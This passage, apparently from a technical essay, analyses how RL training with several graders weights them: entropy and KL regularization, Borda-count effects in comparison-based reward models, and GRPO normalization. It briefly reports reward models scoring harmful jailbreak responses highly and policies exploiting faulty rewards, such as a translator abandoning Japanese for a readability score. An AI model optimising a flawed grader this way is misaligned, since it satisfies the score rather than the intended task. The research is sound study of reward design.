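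In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, an agent that always pulls the first arm can guarantee only 2, because the adversary sets $q=1$ for that arm and adds nothing to it. An agent that pulls each arm half the time guarantees 2.19, because the adversary adds 0.69 to both. The best policy is to pull the first arm with probability 0.73. The adversary then adds 0.31 to the first arm and 1.31 to the second, so both arms give 2.31 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

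In a problem with many states, the adversary picks a separate $q$ in each state. This makes the set of altered rewards s-rectangular, which most lists of graders are not.

Eysenbach and Levine tested this result on 10 more five-armed problems, with each arm's mean reward drawn from a normal distribution. They compared the entropy-regularized agent with fictitious play, a standard method for two-player games in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average past behavior. The entropy-regularized agent converged to the best possible worst-case reward. Fictitious play did about as well when given every arm's reward, but failed when given only the rewards of the arms it pulled. Because the worst-case reward in this test equals the agent's own objective, the average reward plus the entropy, the experiment shows that the agent can maximize that objective from limited feedback, which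 fictitious play couldn't do.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, report a similar comparison on four simulated control tasks. Training led to high ordinary reward with or without the bonus, but to high worst-case reward only with it. This is expected because the worst-case reward again includes the entropy, which the ordinary method was not designed to increase.

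### From a list of rewards to an entropy bonus

The equivalence also runs in the other direction. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularized optimum is a worst-case policy for the set. The result appears in an appendix to the 2019 paper and again in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 sequel. The proof takes a worst-case policy $\pi^*$ and defines the reward as

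$$r(s,a)=\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

With $\alpha=1$, exponentiating this reward gives back $\pi^*$.

In the earlier problem, the first action earns a reward of 10 under grader A, the second earns 4 under grader B, and all other rewards are 0. The worst-case policy takes the first action with probability $2/7$. Setting each action's new reward to the log of its probability under this policy gives $\log(2/7)\approx-1.25$ and $\log(5/7)\approx-0.34$. With an entropy bonus added to these new rewards, the policy is the only optimum, whereas other policies are also optimal under the least favorable mixture of the graders.

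The construction requires finding the worst-case policy first, as Eysenbach and Levine point out. It would also work for any other policy that gives every action some probability, robust or not. It therefore shows that an entropy-regularized objective can express many policies, but it gives no reason to expect a reward function written for another purpose to lead to a robust policy.

They also propose an approximate method that doesn't need the answer in advance. It looks for a reward function $r^*$ that satisfies

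$$\sum_a e^{r^*(a)-R_i(a)}\le1$$

for every reward function $R_i$ on the list. The entropy-regularized objective for $r^*$ is then a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the method makes this bound as high as possible. On 10 problems with five arms and five random reward functions each, its policies achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average. Choosing arms uniformly at random achieved 60%, and planning with each arm's lowest reward on the list achieved 56%. The method can do worse. In the problem with graders A and B, it takes each action about half the time and guarantees 2.02, although 2.86 is possible.

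### A reward set that nobody chose

One objection to the worst-case interpretation is that the formula for entropy determines which reward functions the agent guards against, while the designer may have quite different doubts about the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that any policy that is optimal with a convex regularizer is also optimal for some adversarial reward function, and that the choice of regularizer determines what the adversary can do. A very wide range of training objectives therefore have a worst-case interpretation, including ones that people adopted for unrelated reasons.

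With a plain entropy bonus, the set doesn't include the original reward function. To leave both rewards unchanged, the adversary would need $q=1$ for both arms. Under the original rewards of 2 and 1, the agent that pulls the first arm 73% of the time earns 1.73 on average, below its supposed guarantee of 2.31. Increasing $\alpha$ also shrinks the set, so a larger bonus appears to make the agent less robust.

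In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) remove both oddities by penalizing the policy's distance from a uniform reference policy. This changes the objective only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same, but the set of altered rewards is different. In the two-armed example, the adversary now lowers the first arm's reward by 0.38 and raises the second's by 0.62, so both rewards become 1.62. The new set contains the original rewards, and a larger penalty enlarges it. I think this is the best evidence for the objection, because the same behavior comes with two sets that have opposite properties, and the choice between them depends on a constant that doesn't affect what the agent does.

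The altered rewards can also be implausible. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where reaching a pill gives 5 and stepping in water gives −1. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A designer unsure of the pill's value would probably not have this change in mind.

The equivalence is still useful as a guarantee that one can check. If $\Delta(a)$ is the amount by which the true reward falls short of the one used in training, the agent's guarantee holds whenever

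$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the arms really pay 1.8 and 1.3. With $\beta=1$ the sum is 0.98, so the agent earns at least 1.62, and in fact it earns 1.67. If they pay 1.8 and 1, the sum is 1.11 and the guarantee no longer applies. The agent then earns 1.58. A set of this kind never includes a change that lowers the reward of every action, so it offers no protection against a grader that is simply harsher.

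A designer can also start from the doubts and derive the regularizer from them, as with the earlier penalty for concentrated behavior.

Tests with changes not derived from the entropy formula are better evidence that the entropy bonus helps in practice. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the worst small shift in the hole's position. Robots trained with and without the bonus almost always succeeded when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the robot trained with the bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one. Neither could handle larger shifts. In another test, which displaced an object partway through a pushing task, only the agent with the largest bonus could handle large displacements.

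### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models often use a penalty of this kind with a reference policy that is not uniform. The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the penalty keeps training from changing it too much. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

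where an action $a$ is a whole response to a prompt. If there are several graders and the model can't tell which is active, the averaging argument still applies. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so the model should maximize the mean reward $\bar R$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The best policy, however, is no longer a fixed action. It is

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\bar R(a)/\beta}.$$

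Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this formula to combine models that developers have already trained for separate graders. Let $\pi_z$ be the best policy for grader $z$ alone, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R_z(a)/\beta}$. Since the mixture weights add up to 1,

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\prod_z\pi_z(a)^{w_z}.$$

The best policy for the mean reward is thus a weighted geometric average of the specialists, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. This requires every specialist to have the same reference policy and the same $\beta$.

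In the coding example, with mixture weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a uniform reference and $\beta=2$, the policies are:

| Action | Best policy for A | Best policy for B | Geometric average | One specialist drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize for A | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Specialize for B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Compromise | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Neither specialist compromises often, but compromising is the most common action in their geometric average. An action is likely under this average only if it has a reasonable probability under both specialists, and specializing for one grader has a probability of only about 0.005 under the policy for the other. Drawing a specialist at random for each task instead preserves the behavior of both in proportion to their weights. The geometric average earns a mean reward of 6.30 before the penalty and 6.01 after it, compared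 with 5.52 and 5.38 for the random draw.

The difference depends on the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Compromise under the geometric average | Compromise if one specialist is drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

When the penalty is weak, each specialist almost always chooses the action its grader scores highest, and the geometric average almost always chooses the compromise action. A strong penalty keeps all the policies close to the reference.

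The reference policy also affects the result. Suppose it compromises only 10% of the time and splits the rest of its answers equally between the two specialties. With $\beta=2$, the best policy compromises 21% of the time and specializes for A 58% of the time, even though the mean reward still favors compromising. A trained model's behavior therefore depends on its behavior before training as well as on its graders.

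Wang and colleagues also combine specialists for the worst case. The best policy is again a geometric average, but it uses optimized weights instead of the mixture weights. In the coding example, both weights are 0.5. The policy compromises 58% of the time, but would always compromise without a penalty.

They first subtract a constant from each grader's scores for each prompt, based on the reference policy's scores. This prevents a grader with low scores overall from determining the policy alone. If B took 10 points off every score, worst-case training without this step would produce the specialist for B, which compromises 18% of the time. With it, the policy would still compromise 58% of the time. The step doesn't remove differences in the spread of scores, so a grader whose scores vary more still has more influence.

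In tests on language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as worst-case reinforcement learning, or better, while using much less computing power. The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so averaging the specialists' probabilities for each next token in the same way is generally only an approximation.

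*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) extends the result to other penalties on the distance from the reference. The specialists still determine the best policy for the mean reward, but the rule for combining them depends on the penalty. Under the KL penalty, the rule averages the logarithms of their probabilities, so the average is geometric. The rule describes the exact optimum of one objective, but GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, pools graders differently.

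The KL penalty gives a worst-case guarantee over a set of altered rewards, but neither grader is in that set for any value of $\beta$. Each grader's scores differ from the mean reward by amounts that sum to zero across the three actions, and with a uniform reference this always makes the sum in the guarantee's condition greater than 1. For the policy that compromises 55% of the time, the guarantee is 6.01. The policy earns 7.14 if A is active but only 5.05 if B is, so the guarantee fails for B. A developer who adds a KL penalty therefore gets some worst-case protection, but in this example it doesn't cover the graders that will be used.

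## Which average training with several graders optimizes

The mean reward weights each grader by its probability of being active. A training run rarely computes this average directly. It repeatedly scores a batch of answers and updates the policy, so the average it optimizes depends on how the training code turns scores into updates. The simplest method optimizes the mean reward, but two common practices change the weights.

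### Drawing one grader at a time

The simplest method is REINFORCE. It samples an answer $a$ from the policy, scores it, and moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a)$ points in the direction that makes the answer more probable, and answers with higher scores get a larger push in that direction. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, recall the standard proof that this update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. Single updates are noisy, but on average they point in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

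Now suppose each episode draws grader $z$ with probability $w_z$, whatever the answer is. The average update is

$$\sum_z w_z\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_z(a)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\bar R(a)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]=\nabla_\theta J_{\bar R}(\pi_\theta).$$

Training on one random grader at a time therefore optimizes the graders' mean reward, even if no episode uses that mean as its score. Scoring every answer with all the graders would give the same update on average, but with less noise.

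Take the coding assistant, whose work goes to a test suite (A) with probability 0.6 and to a clarity reader (B) with probability 0.4. Suppose it currently picks each of its three actions a third of the time and has one adjustable parameter per action, which raises that action's probability. The average updates to the parameters are:

| Action | When A scores the work | When B scores the work | Average over graders |
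|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize for A | +1.44 | −1.89 | +0.11 |
| Specialize for B | −1.89 | +1.44 | −0.56 |
| Compromise | +0.44 | +0.44 | +0.44 |

Each grader alone most strongly reinforces the behavior specialized for it. Averaged over many episodes, training most strongly reinforces the compromise behavior, which has the highest mean reward.

The trainer can subtract from the reward any amount that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, even a different amount for each grader, without changing the average update. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so the effects of a constant reward on them cancel on average. But if the training code multiplies grader $z$'s scores by $m_z$, training optimizes a blend of the graders' rewards with weights proportional to $w_zm_z$. These effective weights can differ from the stated ones without anyone having chosen them.

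### What comparisons leave out

Many reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The reward model then learns a score $\hat u$ for each answer, so that differences in score predict the choices:

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single scale of quality behind all the raters' choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what a reward model's scores mean if the choices also depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. Hidden context is a hidden label that affects the choices used to train the grader.

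They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count,

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. The main reason it holds is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against all the others matches its actual win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

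A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner was. Suppose two answers, X and Y, appeal to different raters, and every rater always picks the answer they value more:

| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The reward model scores X higher than Y by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, although Y has the higher average value. If the raters had given numerical scores and the model had minimized squared error, it would have learned the averages and scored Y higher.

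*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can then turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the best policy for these scores gives X about 98% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If a reward model is trained on users' choices, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who depend on the grants.

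A better way of fitting the data can't fully solve the problem, because the comparisons don't show how strongly each rater prefers an answer. If the 40% valued Y at 1 instead of 10, its average value would be 0.4 and X would be the better answer, but every rater would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The learned order does match the order of the average values if hidden context adds independent noise from the same well-behaved distribution to the value of every answer. The example doesn't meet this condition, because values vary far more for Y than for X.

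The ranking also depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose there is a third answer, Z, which the 60% like least and the 40% rank between Y and X. X still beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. Y beats X in 40% of comparisons and Z in all of them, for an average of 70%, so the reward model now scores Y highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this property of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. Y is the better answer here, but adding Z moved it ahead without changing its value to anyone.

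### Helpful and harmless in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the combined data, which did not indicate which criterion the raters had used.

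They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

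| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmless comparisons almost never preferred the harmful response, but its judgments of helpfulness were no better than chance. The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the helpfulness specialist but still preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. This is probably because a response that complies with a jailbreak often looks very helpful, and its apparent helpfulness can offset the harm in the combined score.

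Distributional preference learning, their proposed remedy, makes the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. Scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its range penalizes responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other, much as a percentile criterion would. In one version, this lowered the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

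It also doesn't show that the combined model used the Borda count, since any blend of the two criteria could give an intermediate jailbreak rate. A synthetic experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the Borda count. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8 its value was $a$, and from 0.8 upward its value was either $2a$ or 0, with equal probability. Every option's average value is therefore $a$, but an option at 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, while one at 0.7 wins 80%. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

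### Strong preferences get too little weight

Real raters are less consistent than the ones in the table, and how inconsistent they are partly indicates how much they care. Suppose each rater chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The 60% who slightly prefer X now choose X 73% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer Y almost always choose Y. X wins 44% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores Y higher.

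This correction is limited. If 70% of raters slightly prefer X, it wins at least 51% of comparisons, however much the other 30% value Y. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example of this kind to show that the loss in average value can be arbitrarily large. It also shows that when each rater's values are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers are normally distributed, the reward model learns a weighted average of the raters' values, up to scale. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, so a rater who nearly always makes the same choice between the same two answers gets a low weight. With one standardized feature, a rater whose preferences are ten times as strong as another's has only about twice as much influence.

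Their alternative fits the reward model to predict which answer the majority prefers, and ignores the size of the majority. This ranks the answers correctly if individual values are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then prefers the answer with the higher average. On simulated raters modeled on real people, the method lowered the rate of disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help with X and Y, where the values are far from symmetric and the majority prefers the answer with the lower average.

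Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the loss can get. They limit values to between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves. If each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

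$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

for some population. At $k=5$ this is about 2.5, so a method can end up with 40% of the average value that it could have achieved by knowing everyone's values.

Standard training on comparisons can do much worse. If the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with $k$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in comparisons, almost matches the lower bound. These are worst-case results, so they don't predict the loss for a typical group of raters. They show that much of the distortion comes from how the reward model combines the comparisons, and only part from what comparisons leave out.

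### How GRPO normalizes scores

Graders that give numerical scores avoid this problem, but the training algorithm can bring it back. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and scores them. It then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update uses $A_i$ in place of the reward, so answers that score above the group's average become more likely. If all the answers have the same score, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.

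Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO still maximizes expected reward if it only subtracts the mean. They find that also dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, which for very large groups becomes expected reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy.

With a KL-type penalty of strength $\beta$, their analysis gives a formula for the policy at which training settles. In place of the standard factor $e^{r(a)/\beta}$, GRPO multiplies each answer's reference probability by

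$$\frac{1}{1-A(a)/\beta},$$

where $A(a)$ is the answer's expected advantage. The formula differs from the geometric pooling that the standard penalty produces, because GRPO estimates its penalty in a way that changes the gradient. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta=1$. In very large groups, GRPO ends up giving the better answer about 85% of the time, whether it is better by 0.1 points or by 5. The standard method would give it 52% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

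### Weights that follow the pass rate

Now suppose the training code draws one grader for each group, scores the whole group with it, and normalizes. In very large groups, the average update is

$$\sum_z\frac{w_z}{\sigma_z}\nabla J_z,$$

where $J_z$ is the policy's expected score from grader $z$ and $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of those scores under the current policy. The effective weights are therefore proportional to $w_z/\sigma_z$. This is the same rule as variance voting between moral theories, except that the spread now comes from the policy's own answers.

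For a pass/fail grader with pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Take two graders that are equally likely, one with a pass rate of 0.5 and the other with a pass rate of 0.1. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the effective weights are proportional to 2 and 3.33, which makes them 0.375 and 0.625. As the policy improves, the weights move:

| Pass rate, grader A | Pass rate, grader B | Effective weight of A | Effective weight of B |
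|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A grader gains weight when the policy almost always fails it or almost always passes it. Pass rates also differ between prompts, so an easy prompt and a hard one can have different effective weights at the same point in training.

Small groups weaken the effect. Under the formula that Davis and Recht derive for pass/fail rewards, the weights in the first row become 0.44 and 0.56 in groups of eight and remain equal in groups of two. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the better of two answers always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so only the order of the scores matters.

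This can reproduce the error that comparisons caused. Suppose one grader, drawn 60% of the time, scores X at 1 and Y at 0, and another, drawn 40% of the time, scores X at 0 and Y at 10. After normalization, groups with the same answers produce equally strong updates, toward X under the first grader and toward Y under the second. The first grader scores more groups, so training moves toward X, even though X's mean reward is 0.6 and Y's is 4. The numerical scores contained information about how much better Y was, but the division removed it.

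A designer may also want to remove the scale so that a grader with larger numbers doesn't determine the policy. But then the spread of scores determines how much a point from one grader counts relative to a point from another, and this changes during training as the spread changes.

### Adding the rewards first

Many runs score every answer with all the graders. The code can add the weighted rewards and normalize the total, or normalize each reward before adding them. Normalizing the total divides all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, so their stated relative weights don't change. The totals are 0.6 for X and 4 for Y, so training moves toward Y. Normalizing each reward separately gives the same effective weights as drawing one grader per group, so training moves toward X.

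*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the difference between adding rewards before normalizing and normalizing each one first. If the code adds uncorrelated rewards first, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward. Normalizing each reward first makes both correlations 0.71.

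In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When the rewards were added before normalization, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English outputs had a readability score of 0.99. A language model acting as a judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's translations only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when the rewards were normalized separately. The readability reward was plainly faulty, so the experiment shows that separate normalization can limit the damage from a bad grader whose scores vary widely. If the accuracy scores had varied more than the readability scores, separate normalization would have given the faulty grader more influence.

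Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, criticize adding rewards before normalizing them for a different reason. Suppose groups A and B each contain two answers, scored by two pass/fail graders. The first answer in each group fails both graders. The second passes one grader in group A and both in group B. The totals are (0, 1) and (0, 2), but after normalization both groups have advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so passing both graders gives no stronger signal than passing one. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, adds the results and rescales the sum across the whole batch. Before rescaling, group B's advantages are −1.41 and +1.41.

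*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to continuous rewards in a study of image captioning, with separate scores for correctness, coverage and language. If the code adds the scores before normalizing, it can't distinguish answers with equal totals. This is appropriate for the mean reward, which should treat equal totals equally. Separate normalization distinguishes such answers by weighting the scores differently. Losing the distinction between the groups (0, 1) and (0, 2) is a real loss, however, because the two groups should affect the update by different amounts.

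In the GDPO experiments, separate normalization usually helped. On a task where a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, another 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 29.8% accuracy and finished at 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. GDPO also cut that model's share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

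Liu and colleagues also tried adding the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps (0, 1) and (0, 2) distinct, but the tool-calling model then produced no correctly formatted outputs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Removing the division may have hurt because, when a group's answers are all equally wrong, only the format reward varies, and division scales its small differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

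The same amplification can ruin a run. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, all attempts in a group often fail. If the extra reward then accounts for most of the variation, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient. The largest advantages were about the same size with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three agents became very good at prediction but finished with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division restored normal performance. Adding rewards first therefore preserves the exchange rates within a group but not across a run, because groups where only a minor reward varies can get far too much influence.

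### When one reward saturates

Graders also differ in how quickly a policy learns to satisfy them. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) tracked the two tool-calling rewards under GRPO. Correctness rose quickly and leveled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then and rose mostly afterward. In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, models reached almost the full reward for short answers within about 100 steps, while accuracy first fell and then slowly recovered.

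Once a policy consistently scores near a grader's maximum, the few differences that remain may be mostly noise, but separate normalization still enlarges them. In an example from He and colleagues, fluctuations of 0.05 in a saturated reward become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 that a useful difference in the other reward produces. The average update from a saturated grader shrinks because few failures are left to correct, but more slowly than it would under the mean reward.

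Changing the stated weights may not help much. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25. The algorithm may still have used the weights, since a policy that maximized the mean reward exactly could be just as insensitive to them. In the coding example, the compromise is optimal for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself, so that a short answer earned its reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

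Several methods change the weights during training instead. He et al. weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward counts for less once nearly all answers score well. This improved tool-calling accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over the same algorithm with fixed weights.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately and multiplies its weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward as a fraction of its range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\gamma=1$, a pass/fail grader at a pass rate of 0.99 would have an effective weight of 0.09 relative to one at 0.5, instead of 0.83. The correction can change whether training raises or lowers an answer's probability. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1.5 for format, where the average reward is 0.9, and −1 for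 correctness, where it is 0.4. With equal fixed weights the sum is +0.5, but the corrected sum is $0.1\times1.5-0.6\times1=-0.45$.

Their method had higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, though each was based on a single training run. They acknowledge that a low average reward doesn't always mean improvement is possible. For example, a test suite that contains impossible tests would keep a high weight forever.

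### When no fixed blend describes the run

Training optimizes the same weighted average of the graders throughout a run if the multipliers on their gradients stay in the same proportions. This is true of plain REINFORCE and of GRPO without division by the standard deviation. It is also true if the code normalizes each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured once, before training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this because its reward statistics change rapidly early in training. The initial standard deviations still affect the weights, but normalization no longer changes the weights during training.

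If the proportions change while the graders favor different updates, no single set of weights gives the right update throughout training. Some designers change the weights deliberately. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests image edits and learns from five separately normalized rewards. The weights on the length and diversity rewards change after every batch according to how well the system is doing on each. With ordinary GRPO and sampled graders, the weights change even if the designer meant them to be constant.

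There may still be a fixed objective that isn't a weighted average of rewards. Davis and Recht show that for a single pass/fail grader and very large groups, GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the pass rate $p$, because the derivative of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With several pass/fail graders, each scoring whole groups, the objective for a prompt is therefore

$$\sum_z w_z\cdot2\arcsin\sqrt{p_z}.$$

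The best policy under the arcsine objective can differ from the best policy for the mean reward. Suppose three graders have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each passes a different answer and fails the other two. The mean reward is highest if the policy always gives the first answer. Because of the normalization, the best policy under the arcsine objective is instead random, giving the three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The graders' rewards then have standard deviations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the effective weights are equal, all three answers have the same blended reward, and the updates cancel on average. If training starts with equal probabilities for the three answers, the effective weights start at their stated values and change until they are equal.

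When He and colleagues combine their weighting rule with separate normalization, the method also has a simple objective. For a single prompt, the standard deviations cancel, and each reward's multiplier is inversely proportional to its mean. Training then performs gradient ascent on the sum of the logarithms of the average rewards, which favors policies that do at least moderately well with every grader.

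When graders have more than two possible scores, GRPO may not optimize any single objective. Two policies can have the same average scores but different spreads, and GRPO then weights the graders differently for each policy. The effective weights still describe each individual update.

If one answer fully satisfies every grader, it is best under any positive weights. If training finds that answer, the weights affect only how training reaches it, not the final policy. The weights matter most when the graders conflict, as in the coding example.

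## When a policy can be described as optimal for a blend

So far the weights have come first and the policy second. Someone who studies a trained model usually has the reverse problem. They know the graders and can measure what the policy earns from each one, and they want to know whether the policy maximizes some blend of them. Formally, given a policy $\pi$ and reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_M$, do non-negative weights $w_z$ that sum to 1 exist such that

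$$\sum_z w_z\langle R_z,d^\pi\rangle\ \ge\ \sum_z w_z\langle R_z,d^{\pi'}\rangle\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'\,?$$

As in the basic averaging result, the agent gets no clue about which grader is active, and the grader doesn't affect the transitions.

### One point for each policy

$J_z(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under grader $z$. With two graders, each policy is a point on a graph, with its return under A on the horizontal axis and its return under B on the vertical axis. In the coding example, specializing for the test suite (A) is the point (10, 0), specializing for the clarity reader (B) is (0, 10), and compromising is (7, 7). An assistant that specializes for A half the time and compromises the other half has expected returns of (8.5, 3.5), halfway between the points for those two policies. By randomizing among the three policies, an assistant can reach every point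 of the triangle with these corners.

Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the graders share the same transitions, the reachable points form a polytope, and every corner comes from a deterministic policy that uses only the current state. This follows because the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope and each grader's return is linear in them. To reach a point between those of two policies, the agent can toss a coin before the episode and follow one of the policies throughout. Some Markovian policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture, so the agent can also reach the point without remembering a coin toss.

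On this graph, policies with the same blended return lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. A higher blended return moves the line outward, so the optimal policies are those on the last line that still touches the reachable set. With equal weights, that line touches the triangle only at (7, 7). If A's weight is 0.7, it runs along the edge from (7, 7) to (10, 0), so compromising, specializing for A and every mixture of the two are optimal.

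### When the weights exist

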